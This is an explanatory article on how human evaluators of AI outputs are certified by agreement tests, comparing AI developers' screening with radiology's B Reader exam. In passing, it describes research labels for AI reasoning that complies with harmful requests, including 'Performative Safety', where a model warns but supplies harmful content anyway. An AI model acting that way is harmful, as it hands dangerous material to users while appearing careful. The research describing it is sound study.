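# Agreement thresholds for certifying human evaluators of AI outputs

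## What does it mean to qualify an evaluator by agreement?

An agreement test is used to decide whether a person may evaluate an AI system's outputs. The person (the *candidate*) labels a set of items that experts or established evaluators (the *incumbents*) have already labelled, without seeing those labels (the *reference labels*). The candidate qualifies if their labels match the reference labels at a rate at or above some *threshold*. The test is like an exam whose answer key usually consists of other people's judgements, so what a pass means depends on where those judgements came from.

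### What evaluators do

Most evaluation work consists of three kinds of judgement. A *preference label* records which of two or more AI responses to the same prompt is better. A *safety label* records whether a prompt or response is harmful or breaks a stated policy. A *rubric grade* records a yes or no for each item on a checklist of quality criteria. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, two groups of physicians checked each response against up to 30 criteria, making 82,500 yes-or-no decisions per group.

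These labels are used to train models as well as measure them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses to one prompt, and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs (four responses give 6 pairs, nine give 36). It then trained a reward model to score every response, so that the difference between two scores represented the log odds that a labeller would prefer one response to the other. Finally, it trained the language model by trial and error to write responses that the reward model scored highly. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so a consistent habit in the contractors' judgements could affect the model's responses well beyond the items they had seen.

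Human labellers also produced the test results. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a response gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class.

People still do this work on a large scale. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" among the tasks of workers it engages through data platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms in the eleven months to April 2026. It is harder to find out how developers now choose these people. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documents of six model families and found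 that almost all the detail about annotators comes from the early projects, and that later ones rely more on model-generated feedback.

### The test, step by step

Chalkidis found that the early projects that published details screened candidates on reading comprehension, grasp of the guidelines and agreement with the development team's own ratings. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, list passing a "Gold Set" before starting as better practice. They contrast this with the common practice of providing a PDF of instructions, starting production work immediately and checking quality once the data are in.

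A qualification test needs items that require the same distinctions as the job. OpenAI wanted people who would notice sensitive content, so its researchers assembled prompts and responses, some of which were toxic, sexual, violent or political. *MENLO* (2025), which studies how native-like AI responses sound in 47 languages, used a separate practice test for each quality its expert annotators would rate, such as tone or fluency. The examples were in English, so a pass showed that a candidate understood the categories, but not how well they would apply them in another language.

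Next, someone has to set the reference labels. For *MENLO*, the researchers labelled the test sets themselves. When several experts set the labels, *Thomson* (2026) recommends that they label independently before any discussion and then reconcile only selected cases. If they talk first, their agreement may reflect the view of whoever spoke most confidently.

The candidate then labels the items blind, the tester compares the two sets of labels, and a decision follows. It need not be a bare pass or fail. *MENLO* sent people below the mark back for retraining. In the examination that *Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes, for annotators of Russian-language model output, a supervisor who found a mismatch read the candidate's written comments to judge how far apart the two answers really were. OpenAI combined agreement on sensitive content and on rankings with two other criteria, and made the final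 choice by judgement, working from anonymised results so that nobody could favour a candidate by name. (The marks themselves vary a good deal between projects.)

Evaluators can be tested again after they qualify. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in comments on Bangladesh's July uprising, the researchers kept mixing *gold items*, items with a reference label, into ordinary work at a rate of 2%. They paused, retrained and retested anyone whose agreement slipped.

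Qualifying evaluators by agreement depends mainly on hiding the answer key from candidates, because a match is evidence about a candidate only if the candidate could not have copied the answer. People are influenced by answers they can see. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five annotators attached labels to quotations. All five agreed fully on 8% of the quotations when working unaided, and on 38% when the interface highlighted an AI model's suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-supplied figures in emissions tables showed a weak tendency to let errors stand, and those who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more.

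Visible suggestions may do little damage to the labels, at least in some tasks. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that people labelling video with pre-filled suggestions agreed with one another more than unaided people did (0.67 against 0.62 on a measure of how similarly they grouped the footage), and matched the consensus labels just as well. But suggestions are still a problem in a qualification test, even when they improve the labels, because the tester can't tell how the candidate would have done alone.

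The people who write the answer key may also need to work without seeing others' labels. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should act on a user's remembered preferences, did not show the researchers' own labels to the annotators who set its reference labels, and it kept only items on which all three annotators agreed. Keeping only these items makes the key clear, but an exam built the same way would contain few of the borderline cases on which evaluators differ most.

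### Four kinds of reference

The basis for a reference label determines whether a candidate whose label differs from it has made a mistake, and what kind of mistake.

The correct label may be an independently known fact. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth". Labeling this claim "false" is wrong whatever a panel thinks, and if the answer key makes that mistake, a candidate can prove it by looking up the fact. *Accuracy*, the share of items to which an evaluator gives the true label, has its clearest meaning in such cases.

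The reference may be a written policy, such as a platform's rules on hate speech. A label is then wrong if it misapplies the policy, whatever the labeller thinks of it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive labelling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They split 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Average agreement between annotators was 73.9% in the group that gave their personal views, 72.5% in the group asked to apply "the criteria for hate speech" with only a short definition, and 93.7% in the group given detailed guidelines. It seems a policy can serve as a reference only once someone has written it out in detail. Even then it will have gaps, and a mismatch may be due to a bad guideline as easily as to a bad candidate.

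The reference is often expert judgement. A physician can assess whether a chatbot's medical advice handles follow-up adequately, and there may be a correct answer, but the people writing the answer key don't have it. "Wrong" then means "not what the experts concluded", which is weaker evidence of a mistake the more the experts differ. The physicians in *ClinConsensus* agreed substantially but unevenly, and hard cases often involved responses that were broadly plausible but omitted things like emergency thresholds or medication limits. A candidate who disagrees with the panel on such a response may be careless, or may have seen something the panel missed.

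Some labels are matters of taste, such as which of two birthday poems is nicer, and it is not obvious that these can be wrong. Chew and colleagues offer one sense in which they can. They write annotator i's own truth about item j as μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is the shared reading and δ_ij is that annotator's stable departure from it. On this account, an error is a label that the annotator would not stand by later. An agreement test with a single answer key counts all of δ_ij as error.

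How "error" is defined can reverse a finding. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the pooled answers without knowing whose they were. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error as other items when "error" meant departing from the consensus, but somewhat lower odds (a ratio of 0.68) when it meant rejecting one's own earlier answer. Some of the ninefold difference results from the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify which items were ambiguous. Still, annotators stood by many of the answers that counted as errors against the consensus.

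Röttger and colleagues conclude that when annotators are asked for their personal judgement, agreement statistics can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well an annotator performs. This is a problem for preference labels. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations asked labellers to weigh whether each response was truthful, harmless and helpful, and to fall back on which one they would rather receive from an assistant. A single label can therefore depend on fact, policy, expertise and taste, and a mismatch with the key does not show which of these the candidate judged differently.

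### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The simplest score is the *agreement rate*, the share of items to which the candidate and the reference give the same label. Suppose a test has 100 AI responses, and a panel of incumbents has flagged 20 of them as unsafe. The candidate also flags 20, including 14 that the panel flagged.

| | Panel: unsafe | Panel: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: unsafe | 14 | 6 | 20 |
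| Candidate: safe | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two agree on 14 + 74 = 88 responses, an agreement rate of 88%.

How good is that? Imagine a candidate who flagged 20 responses by drawing lots. On average this person and the panel would both say "unsafe" for 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the items and both say "safe" for 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. They would agree 68% of the time with no skill involved. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes this into account:

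kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.20 / 0.32 = 0.625, so the candidate's agreement is five eighths of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, by the medical statistician Martin Bland, gives an example that shows why agreement is corrected for chance. One observer says "yes" to 20 of 100 cases, and a second says "no" to all of them. They agree on 80% of the cases, but kappa is 0. In a safety test with the same split, a candidate could flag nothing, learn nothing about the policy, and still pass any threshold set below 80% raw agreement.

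The main problem with kappa is that it depends on *prevalence*, the share of items in each category, so a value from one set of items does not carry over to another. Both scores also leave out information a safety team would want. The candidate above missed 6 of the 20 responses that the panel thought unsafe, or 30%, which "88% agreement" does not reveal. Neither score shows who was right about the 12 disputed responses, or whether the panel and the candidate were both wrong about some of the other 88.

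### One person or a whole dataset

Certification is easy to confuse with a reliability study because both use the same statistics. Certification compares one candidate with a reference to decide whether that person qualifies, while a reliability study compares all the annotators with one another to describe the data they produced. A group's average agreement can be respectable even if one annotator is very poor, and annotators who each passed a test can still produce conflicting labels.

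InstructGPT's figures show that passing a screening test and agreeing with other labelers can be only loosely connected. The contractors whose labels trained the model had all passed the screening, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This comparison is not a proper test of the screening, because OpenAI hired the second group to see whether the model suited people who had not trained it, and the screening also selected for sensitivity to harmful content. The 72.6% figure measures agreement across the group and is not a standard that individual contractors met.

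A study of hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), used both kinds of measurement. The researchers recruited eight annotators and kept six after a 50-item qualification test. They then measured agreement among the annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.49 on a pilot of 200 items and 0.43 on 950 items from the main study. Both values are moderate, even though all the annotators had qualified. Agreement between pairs of annotators varied by topic, from 56–69% of items in contested areas to over 90% in clear-cut ones.

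To find out whether the majority label was usable anyway, the researchers had an outside expert relabel 120 items without seeing the annotators' answers. The expert's average kappa with individual annotators was 0.65, higher than the 0.47 the annotators averaged with each other. This could happen if the annotators and the expert shared a view of the correct labels, and the annotators made scattered errors while the expert applied it more consistently. The result would be the same if that shared view were mistaken.

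## What tests do AI developers and annotation vendors set?

The most detailed public accounts of these tests from large developers date from 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI and Meta described how they chose annotators for InstructGPT and Llama 2. More recent accounts come mostly from research teams building benchmarks, who may need only a dozen annotators. The tests differ in length, scoring method and pass mark, and the testers hardly ever explain why they chose a particular pass mark.

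### OpenAI's soft cutoffs

OpenAI found its candidates through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates had to flag sensitive content, rank responses, and write their own responses to a few prompts that called for tact. OpenAI looked for 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flags, 75% on the rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses.

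OpenAI described these as soft cutoffs. It also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, because it wanted the team to cover many groups but could not legally hire by demographic category. A fixed pass mark ignores what a candidate would add to the team's coverage. A candidate with 74% agreement who knows about a group that nobody else covers may be a better choice than one with 80% whose knowledge duplicates the rest of the team's.

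Whether 75% was a high bar depends on how often the InstructGPT researchers agreed with one another on the screening items, which OpenAI did not publish. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If the InstructGPT researchers agreed about as often on their ranking items, a candidate had to match them roughly as well as they matched each other, which is demanding. But the screening items may have been easier to agree on. OpenAI also did not publish the number of items or how many candidates it turned away.

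OpenAI also changed its standard after the test. It instructed contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, and the researchers kept amending the instructions in between. A candidate who matched the researchers' rankings had therefore shown that they understood what the researchers meant by quality at the time of the test, and OpenAI had to rely on training and a shared chat room to keep contractors up to date.

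### Meta's four tests

Meta used a longer and more formal procedure for Llama 2, the family of models it released in 2023. Candidates first took a timed language test of about 50 minutes, with three parts covering grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They needed 90% on the first part to continue, and then an average score of 4 on the other two. In a final writing test, they chose at least 6 of 18 prompts to answer and needed an average score above 4 from Meta's reviewers.

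The two tests in between measured agreement. One had 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two writing exercises. Candidates passed if they agreed with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and scored 4 out of 5 for the writing. The other had 31 questions, in which candidates graded single answers and ranked different answers to the same prompt. Here they had to agree with the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 questions, so the lowest passing score was 27 out of 31, or 87%. (With so few questions, luck decides some of the cases near the mark.)

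Meta's pass mark was higher than OpenAI's, but the percentages alone don't show which test was harder to pass, since a tester can raise everybody's score by choosing clearer items. The difficulty of Meta's test depends particularly on how it built the answer key for the 31 questions. Its staff collected answers from several team members before testing anyone, which is better than relying on one person, but Meta did not say how it combined them. If it kept only the questions on which its staff were unanimous, 27 out of 31 is a fairly modest requirement. If it also kept questions that divided them, a candidate could lose marks for agreeing with some of Meta's staff.

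Besides testing annotators, Meta had a team of content managers read each response that annotators wrote as a training example and approve, edit or reject it. Meta's account of this review does not cover the preference labels, where there is no text to correct and a bad judgement is harder to spot.

### How few survive an open call

OpenAI and Meta published no pass rates. The best figures on how many people drop out come from *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023), a study that sought reliable judges of machine-written summaries on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can take on small paid tasks. The study tested 200 workers in four rounds of 50. It admitted only workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%.

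Each worker read definitions and worked examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and then judged three summaries. For each summary they answered six yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was coherent and whether everything in it came from the original article. The researchers scored the answers against their own ratings. To catch workers who were not reading, the last document also contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Sixty-two workers failed this check. Of the others, 8 made no mistakes and 18 made one, and these 26 passed.

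The next stage tested stamina with ten batches, each containing an article and four summaries. Workers rated on a ten-point scale how well each summary captured the important information. Ratings were not checked against an answer key, and every worker who finished passed. Nineteen of the 26 workers started and 12 finished, or 6% of the original 200. When the researchers offered these 12 a further job of 30 batches, 8 completed it within a week. Finding each of the 12 cost about $43.

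This filter still let through at least one person who probably wasn't trying. One of the 12 made only one mistake in the qualification test, but then submitted most of the stamina batches faster than a typical reader could have read the articles. The researchers noticed because this worker's ratings agreed poorly with everyone else's.

The filter produced workers who agreed with each other more. In the 30-batch job, the 8 filtered workers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had met only the platform's basic requirements. There is less evidence that their scores were right. Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' scores with those of a group of experts on 50 questions from the job and found a rank correlation of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The sample was too small to conclude much from this, as the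 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65. But GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' on the same questions, so the experts' judgements were not just noise.

One possible explanation is that the job differed from the test. Workers qualified by answering yes-or-no questions about a summary and its source, but the job was to compare two summaries and score from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one appeared in the other. The researchers suggest adding a check on correctness to the later stages.

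### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Five recent projects describe their tests in enough detail to compare with these. Two were mentioned earlier, *Eye of Judgement* and the study of Bangladesh's July uprising, whose annotators labelled social media comments rather than AI outputs. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models and the preference labels used to train them. For *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled individual sentences in which AI models reason towards complying with harmful requests. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 10,000 everyday moral dilemmas in Chinese for testing the values models express.

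| Project | Items in the agreement test | Source of the key | Pass mark | Who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Not given | OpenAI researchers | About 75% on flags and on comparisons | About 40 hired; number tested not given |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | 42 and 31 questions | Meta team | 80%; more than 26 of 31 | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | 3 summaries, 6 judgements each | The researchers | At most one mistake | 26 of 200 |
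| *Eye of Judgement* (2025) | Not given | Supervisor in each field | "Matching coefficient" of 0.7 | Not given |
| Kocoń and colleagues (2025) | 100 | Project experts | Not given | Not given; 70 applied |
| Kakkar and colleagues (2026) | Not given | Presumably the researchers, who wrote the test | Above 60% | 8 of 12 |
| Hao and colleagues (2026) | 50 | Project experts | Kappa of 0.75 | Not given |
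| *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) | Not given | Not given | Kappa of 0.65 | 14 of 14 |

The pass marks are not directly comparable. The 60% that Kakkar and colleagues required is numerically the lowest, but their candidates had to choose among 16 labels. If all 16 were equally common, random guessing would be right about 6% of the time, and 60% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.57. OpenAI's 75% on a yes-or-no flag would correspond to a kappa of only 0.50 if the two answers were equally common. Random guessing may be the wrong baseline for the 16-label test, though, because the test concentrated on pairs of labels that are easily confused. A candidate who could always narrow the choice to the right pair, but then guessed between the two, would score about 50%, not far below the pass mark. The "matching coefficient" of 0.7 in *Eye of Judgement* is even harder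 to compare, because the researchers do not define it. Annotators there scored most criteria as 0, 1 or 2, so 0.7 could mean exact matches on 70% of the scores or something more lenient.

Pass rates are no easier to compare, because they depend on who applied. Zhang and colleagues passed 13% of an anonymous crowd at the first stage. The study of hate speech on TikTok kept six of eight recruits, and Kakkar and colleagues kept eight of twelve. In the Bangladesh study all 14 passed, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.81, the lowest only 0.01 above the threshold. They were native speakers who had lived through the events and had completed a pilot round of training, so it is quite plausible that they were all good enough. But because the test excluded nobody, it served as a check on the training rather than as a way to select candidates.

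### What candidates had to do

The sentence-labelling test shows how hard it is to make a short exam resemble the job. Kakkar and colleagues gave candidates isolated sentences in a spreadsheet, along with the full definitions, and told them not to use AI tools. The test stressed several pairs of labels, including "Risk Acknowledgement", where a model notes a danger, and "Performative Safety", where it adds a warning but supplies the harmful content anyway. The researchers explain that some labels depend on context. A warning that an activity is illegal belongs in the first category if the model then refuses and in the second if it then helps, which a candidate can't tell from the sentence alone. The exam may therefore have marked down careful people for hesitating, although candidates could choose "Other" and explain why.

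The eight people who passed worked in two groups of four. Agreement within each group was good, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.74 in one and 0.80 in the other. By then they had the surrounding text. These results are encouraging about the labellers and the definitions, but they are not evidence that 60% was the right pass mark, because the four who failed never did the job.

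Hao and colleagues set the most demanding sequence of requirements. Applicants needed at least a master's degree, 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test, and a kappa above 0.75 with the experts' labels on 50 practice items. Those who passed studied difficult cases and did rounds of simulated annotation. Software then compared their labels with the reference labels and produced a report, and they could repeat this until their consistency was high enough. To start annotating, they had to pass a final closed-book exam, again with 50 items and a kappa of at least 0.75.

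Repeated practice with feedback teaches candidates the guidelines, but it also means they can pass by learning to predict the experts' answers without agreeing with them. This hardly matters in most labelling jobs, but these annotators helped decide which dilemmas and justifications belong in a test of values. The eligibility rules also required "no obvious value biases". Hao and colleagues do not say how anyone checked this, and a person whose values differ from the experts' could easily look biased to them.

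The Polish project recruited its external annotators through a contractor, KODA.AI, but a national research institute, NASK, wrote the recruitment test. Applicants rated model responses from 1 to 5, justified their low ratings, corrected faulty responses, and wrote better answers where a response was inadequate. Kocoń and colleagues selected people for clear justifications and knowledge of the field as well as for consistency with the reference ratings. The recruits then rated and ranked 100 items with known labels and received individual feedback. They could start real work only if their agreement met the "project thresholds".

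Passing these tests did not qualify external annotators to judge sensitive material. They handled neutral prompts, such as general writing tasks and factual questions, while NASK's own annotators, who had extra training in ethics and safety, handled all prompts on controversial, toxic or adversarial subjects. This division was partly meant to protect people from distressing content. It was also sensible because good agreement on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how someone will judge difficult ones. Meta and OpenAI addressed the same problem by including sensitive items in their exams.

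### What a pass replaces

A qualification test costs money, and testers usually expect to recover some of it by checking less afterwards. *Eye of Judgement* describes training annotators on examples that were clearly good, clearly bad or hard to call, with notes on how to reason about the hard ones, and then testing the annotators. According to the paper, two annotators per item were enough for the specialist criteria because the project had selected only good ones. The project used three to five crowd workers per item for criteria like attractive formatting and natural-sounding speech. It collected more than 400,000 human scores in total, so each extra annotator per item would have been expensive.

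The saving comes with a risk that mistakes will go unnoticed. A disagreement between two annotators shows that something is wrong but not who is mistaken. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because both had learned from examples chosen by the same panel and passed an exam written by its supervisor, and so may well make the same mistakes. The Bangladesh study also used two annotators per comment but sent every disagreement to a senior validator. This happened for 21.6% of the comments, even though every annotator had passed the test.

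In *HarmThoughts*, the eight screened annotators labelled 691 sentences between them. Kakkar and colleagues then drew on these for examples in their instructions to an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled all 56,931 sentences in the dataset, about 82 for every one that a person had labelled. If the annotators had consistently misread something, the model could have repeated the mistake across the dataset. The researchers reduced this risk by going over disagreements with the whole group before settling the labels, which would catch a mistake that one or two people made but not one that everybody shared.

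### Where the numbers come from

None of the eight projects explains its pass mark. Most of the marks are round numbers, such as 60%, 75%, 80% or a kappa of 0.75, and convention and the need to hire enough people probably influenced them heavily. Zhang and colleagues come closest to an empirical argument, but for the length of a test rather than its pass mark. They chose ten batches for their stamina stage partly because they found that a worker had to complete at least eight batches (32 ratings) before they could statistically distinguish the worker's ratings from random ones.

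To justify a cutoff, a developer would need to know how people with different test scores perform later. The clearest way to find out is to admit some candidates who score below the cutoff and compare their work with everyone else's. This takes little extra work in a large project, where several people label each item anyway. No project in the table set out to do this, though OpenAI came close when it recruited a second, unscreened group of contractors for another purpose.

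An easier way to test a cutoff is to compare the people who passed, which requires no failed candidates. Annotators in the Bangladesh study had test kappas ranging from 0.66 to 0.81, and the researchers recorded each disputed comment's two original labels and the senior validator's decision. They could check whether validators overruled people near 0.66 more often than people near 0.81. If they didn't, score differences within that range would be of little use to the testers, and any cutoff in it would be arbitrary. The published results describe only the group as a whole.

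The right pass mark also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Rejecting a good candidate matters little when 70 people have applied, but a lot when only a few speak the language. A bad evaluator does more damage if a model will copy their labels than if four other people label the same item. This reasoning supports a fairly strict test in *HarmThoughts*, though with 12 candidates the researchers could not lose many.

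None of these projects reports how often the people who wrote the key agreed with one another on the test items, which is equally important. In most of the projects, those people had also written the guidelines. This gives them some authority over labels for categories they invented, as in *HarmThoughts*, but less over which of two answers is better. Meta said its 31 questions measured agreement with "our preferences".

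### What vendors and developers disclose

Much of the recruiting happens through companies that supply annotators, and the credentials these companies give workers vary in value. On Mechanical Turk, a worker's approval rate is the share of their past work that customers accepted. All 200 workers in Zhang and colleagues' study had a rate of at least 99%, and 31% of them failed a check that only required them to read the instructions. Customers seem to approve nearly everything, so the rate excludes hardly anyone.

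Careful vetting by a vendor can improve agreement among workers. Zhang and colleagues also hired eight workers through CloudResearch, a company that offers access to screened participants, and gave them the same 30-batch job. Their alpha was 0.51, close to the 0.53 of the workers who had passed the researchers' own test, at a similar cost per worker. Their correlation with the experts was 0.08, which was as low and as uncertain as the other group's. A customer may therefore be able to hire consistent annotators through a vendor, but a vendor's assurance that its workers are "high quality" should be treated as a claim about consistency until someone has compared their labels with a trustworthy key. Perhaps for this reason, both OpenAI and the Polish consortium wrote their own tests for workers supplied by a vendor.

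Chalkidis's survey showed that the developers of the most widely used models now say less about these tests than they did. The early accounts from OpenAI and Meta gave the subjects of each test, the cutoffs and, in Meta's case, the number of questions, but not how many people failed. The recent tests in the table come from university groups, a publicly funded Polish consortium and the Russian bank Sber, so they don't establish whether the largest developers follow similar procedures.

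Developers have good reason to keep test items secret, because candidates could learn the answers from published items and the test would no longer measure their ability. That reason doesn't apply to the number of items, the pass mark, the share of candidates who pass, or the agreement among the people who wrote the answer key. Publishing these would barely help candidates, and outsiders need all of them to judge what it means when a developer says that qualified evaluators checked its model.

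## How does radiology certify readers, and how do certified readers behave?

Radiologists have taken tests of this kind for about fifty years, and their field has published much of what AI developers leave out, including failure rates and, in some cases, how people who passed later did the work. The best documented test is the B Reader examination, which qualifies US physicians to classify chest X-rays for pneumoconiosis, a group of lung diseases caused by inhaling dust that includes black lung disease in coal miners.

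### Why the programme began

In 1969 Congress passed a law entitling coal miners to periodic chest X-rays. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, has run the screening since 1970. Physicians classify the films using a system published by the International Labour Office (ILO). They compare each film with standard films and record, among other things, the profusion of small opacities, or how thickly small shadows are scattered over the lungs. The scale has four categories, from 0 to 3, divided into 12 steps. A reader who chooses category 1 after seriously considering 0 writes 1/0, and 0/1 means the reverse. Compensation programmes often treat 1/0 as evidence of disease and 0/1 as normal, so a miner's claim can depend on a single step.

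At first, up to three physicians read each film. An A Reader at the local clinic, who might have had only a two-day course, classified it first, and then a B Reader did. If the two disagreed, a senior radiologist decided. At the time, the B Readers were 24 radiologists with long experience of dust disease who had not taken an exam. *The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health B Reader Certification Program* (Halldin, Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes how much the readings still varied between physicians. Readers had particular trouble telling a healthy lung from one with the mildest disease, and those with less training tended to find more disease. NIOSH commissioned a proficiency exam from Johns Hopkins University, and from 1976 physicians became B Readers by passing it.

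### Six scores instead of one

The original exam gave candidates six hours to classify 125 films, just under three minutes each. An expert panel's classifications served as the answer key. Examiners calculated six scores that summed to a total out of 100, and candidates needed 50 to pass. The table gives the average scores of candidates who sat the exam between 1987 and 2018.

| Component | Maximum | Average, passed | Average, failed |
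|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether small opacities are present | 20 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Over- or under-reading | 10 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| Inconsistency index | 30 | 19.2 | 10.0 |
| Large opacities | 20 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Pleural disease (in the lining of the lungs) | 10 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Other findings | 10 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

The over-reading score and the inconsistency index separate two faults that an agreement rate combines. If a candidate places every film one step higher than the panel does, the average difference is one step, and the candidate loses points for over-reading. The difference never varies, so the candidate loses nothing for inconsistency. Another candidate might be two steps too high on half of the films and two steps too low on the rest. The average difference is then zero, so this candidate has no tendency to over-read, but the standard deviation of the differences is two steps,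 which worsens the inconsistency index.

Consistency was worth three times as many points as the absence of a lean. There is a case for this weighting, because a programme can adjust for a reader's known, steady lean but not for scatter. But it also meant that a physician with a marked lean could pass, even after losing some points for agreement on borderline films.

Adding up the component scores also let people pass despite doing badly on pleural disease. Those who passed averaged only 2.4 out of 10 on that component, barely more than those who failed. The certificate was therefore very weak evidence that its holder could recognise pleural disease, which matters a great deal in asbestos cases. The recertification exam, which NIOSH introduced in 1984, gave pleural disease 20 points, and people who passed that exam averaged 11.6 on the component.

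AI developers could calculate separate scores for leaning and scatter from the labels they already collect, at least where evaluators use a scale. For yes-or-no safety labels, they could compare how often "unsafe" appears in a candidate's labels and in the reference labels.

### Who passes

The average pass rate between 1987 and 2018 was 40.4% for first certification and 82.6% for recertification. The median scores were 44.3 and 59.2. Recertification candidates would be expected to score higher because they have already passed once and may use the classification every week. Readers who expect to fail may also let their certificates lapse, which would raise the recertification pass rate even if no one improved.

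The 40.4% probably refers to exam sittings, not people. Candidates who fail can retake the exam after 90 days, as often as they like, so the share who eventually pass is likely to be higher, partly because they study more and partly because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Of the physicians who took an exam in this period, 53.0% did so only once and 20.6% did so more than three times, including scheduled recertifications.

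The exam mostly excluded candidates who saw disease where the panel saw none. Candidates who failed had a false-negative rate for small opacities of about 7%, the same as those who passed, but their false-positive rate was about twice as high (roughly 32% versus 16%, calculated from the ratios that Halldin and colleagues report). Excluding them is good if the panel was right about the faintest shadows, but if the panel tended to miss early disease, the exam would have excluded some of the physicians who could see it.

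### A new exam and a shrinking pool

NIOSH and the American College of Radiology have since introduced a new exam with 72 images. According to NIOSH, candidates have four hours for the images and another 20 minutes for multiple-choice questions. They must pass each of five parts, which cover knowledge of the classification, image quality, small opacities, large opacities and pleural abnormalities. Skill with small opacities can no longer make up for failing to recognise pleural disease. The answer key comes from ILO experts' classifications, and on many items candidates receive partial credit for an answer close to the experts'.

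Passing every part of an exam is harder than passing any one part. On the new exam, 88% of candidates passed the image-quality part at their first attempt. If the other four parts were equally easy and a candidate's results on the parts were unrelated, only 53% would pass all five. The results are probably related, because a good reader tends to do well on every part, and that would raise the figure.

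The number of B Readers fell from 772 in 1993 to 189 in 2025, according to *Efforts to Enhance Participation* (2025). Physicians now use CT scans for most diagnoses, so fewer of them learn to read plain chest X-rays in detail. In 2018 the average B Reader was 62 years old and had held the certificate for 22 years. Federal rules on silica dust from 2016 and 2024 have also increased the number of X-rays that need a B Reader. Some people have suggested opening the exam to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, which would increase the number of candidates without lowering the pass mark. AI developers who require credentials that the work may not need could also widen eligibility this way.

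### Are certified readers better?

Screening records from 1979 to 2015 include 79,185 films that both an A Reader and a B Reader classified. A Readers found small opacities at 1/0 or above in 7.3% of the films, and B Readers in 3.4%. Kappa for the presence of small opacities was only 0.23. These figures imply that the two readers agreed on about 92% of the films, but that percentage is high largely because most of the films were plainly normal.

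Certification may not explain the difference, because the B Readers also had far more practice. The 34 B Readers had classified an average of 2,329 of these films each, compared with 276 for the 287 A Readers. Still, the comparison suggests that general professional standing is a poor substitute for a specific test or for practice at the task. Kappa hardly changed when the analysis included only the radiologists in both groups.

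The records also do not establish that B Readers were more accurate. B Readers agreed with the programme's final classification of each film more than A Readers did (a kappa of 0.63 against 0.52). But that classification was made up of these same readings, and when an A Reader and a B Reader disagreed, additional B Readers settled the disagreement.

Attfield and Petsonk (2004), in *Proficiency, Procedures, and "B" Readers' Classifications of Radiographs for Pneumoconiosis*, write that no gold standard exists for ILO classifications in any setting, so there may be no independent answer to compare readings with. They point out that the classifications correlate with dust exposure, with the dust found in people's lungs and with mortality. The readings as a whole therefore track something real, but these correlations don't show who is right about a disputed film.

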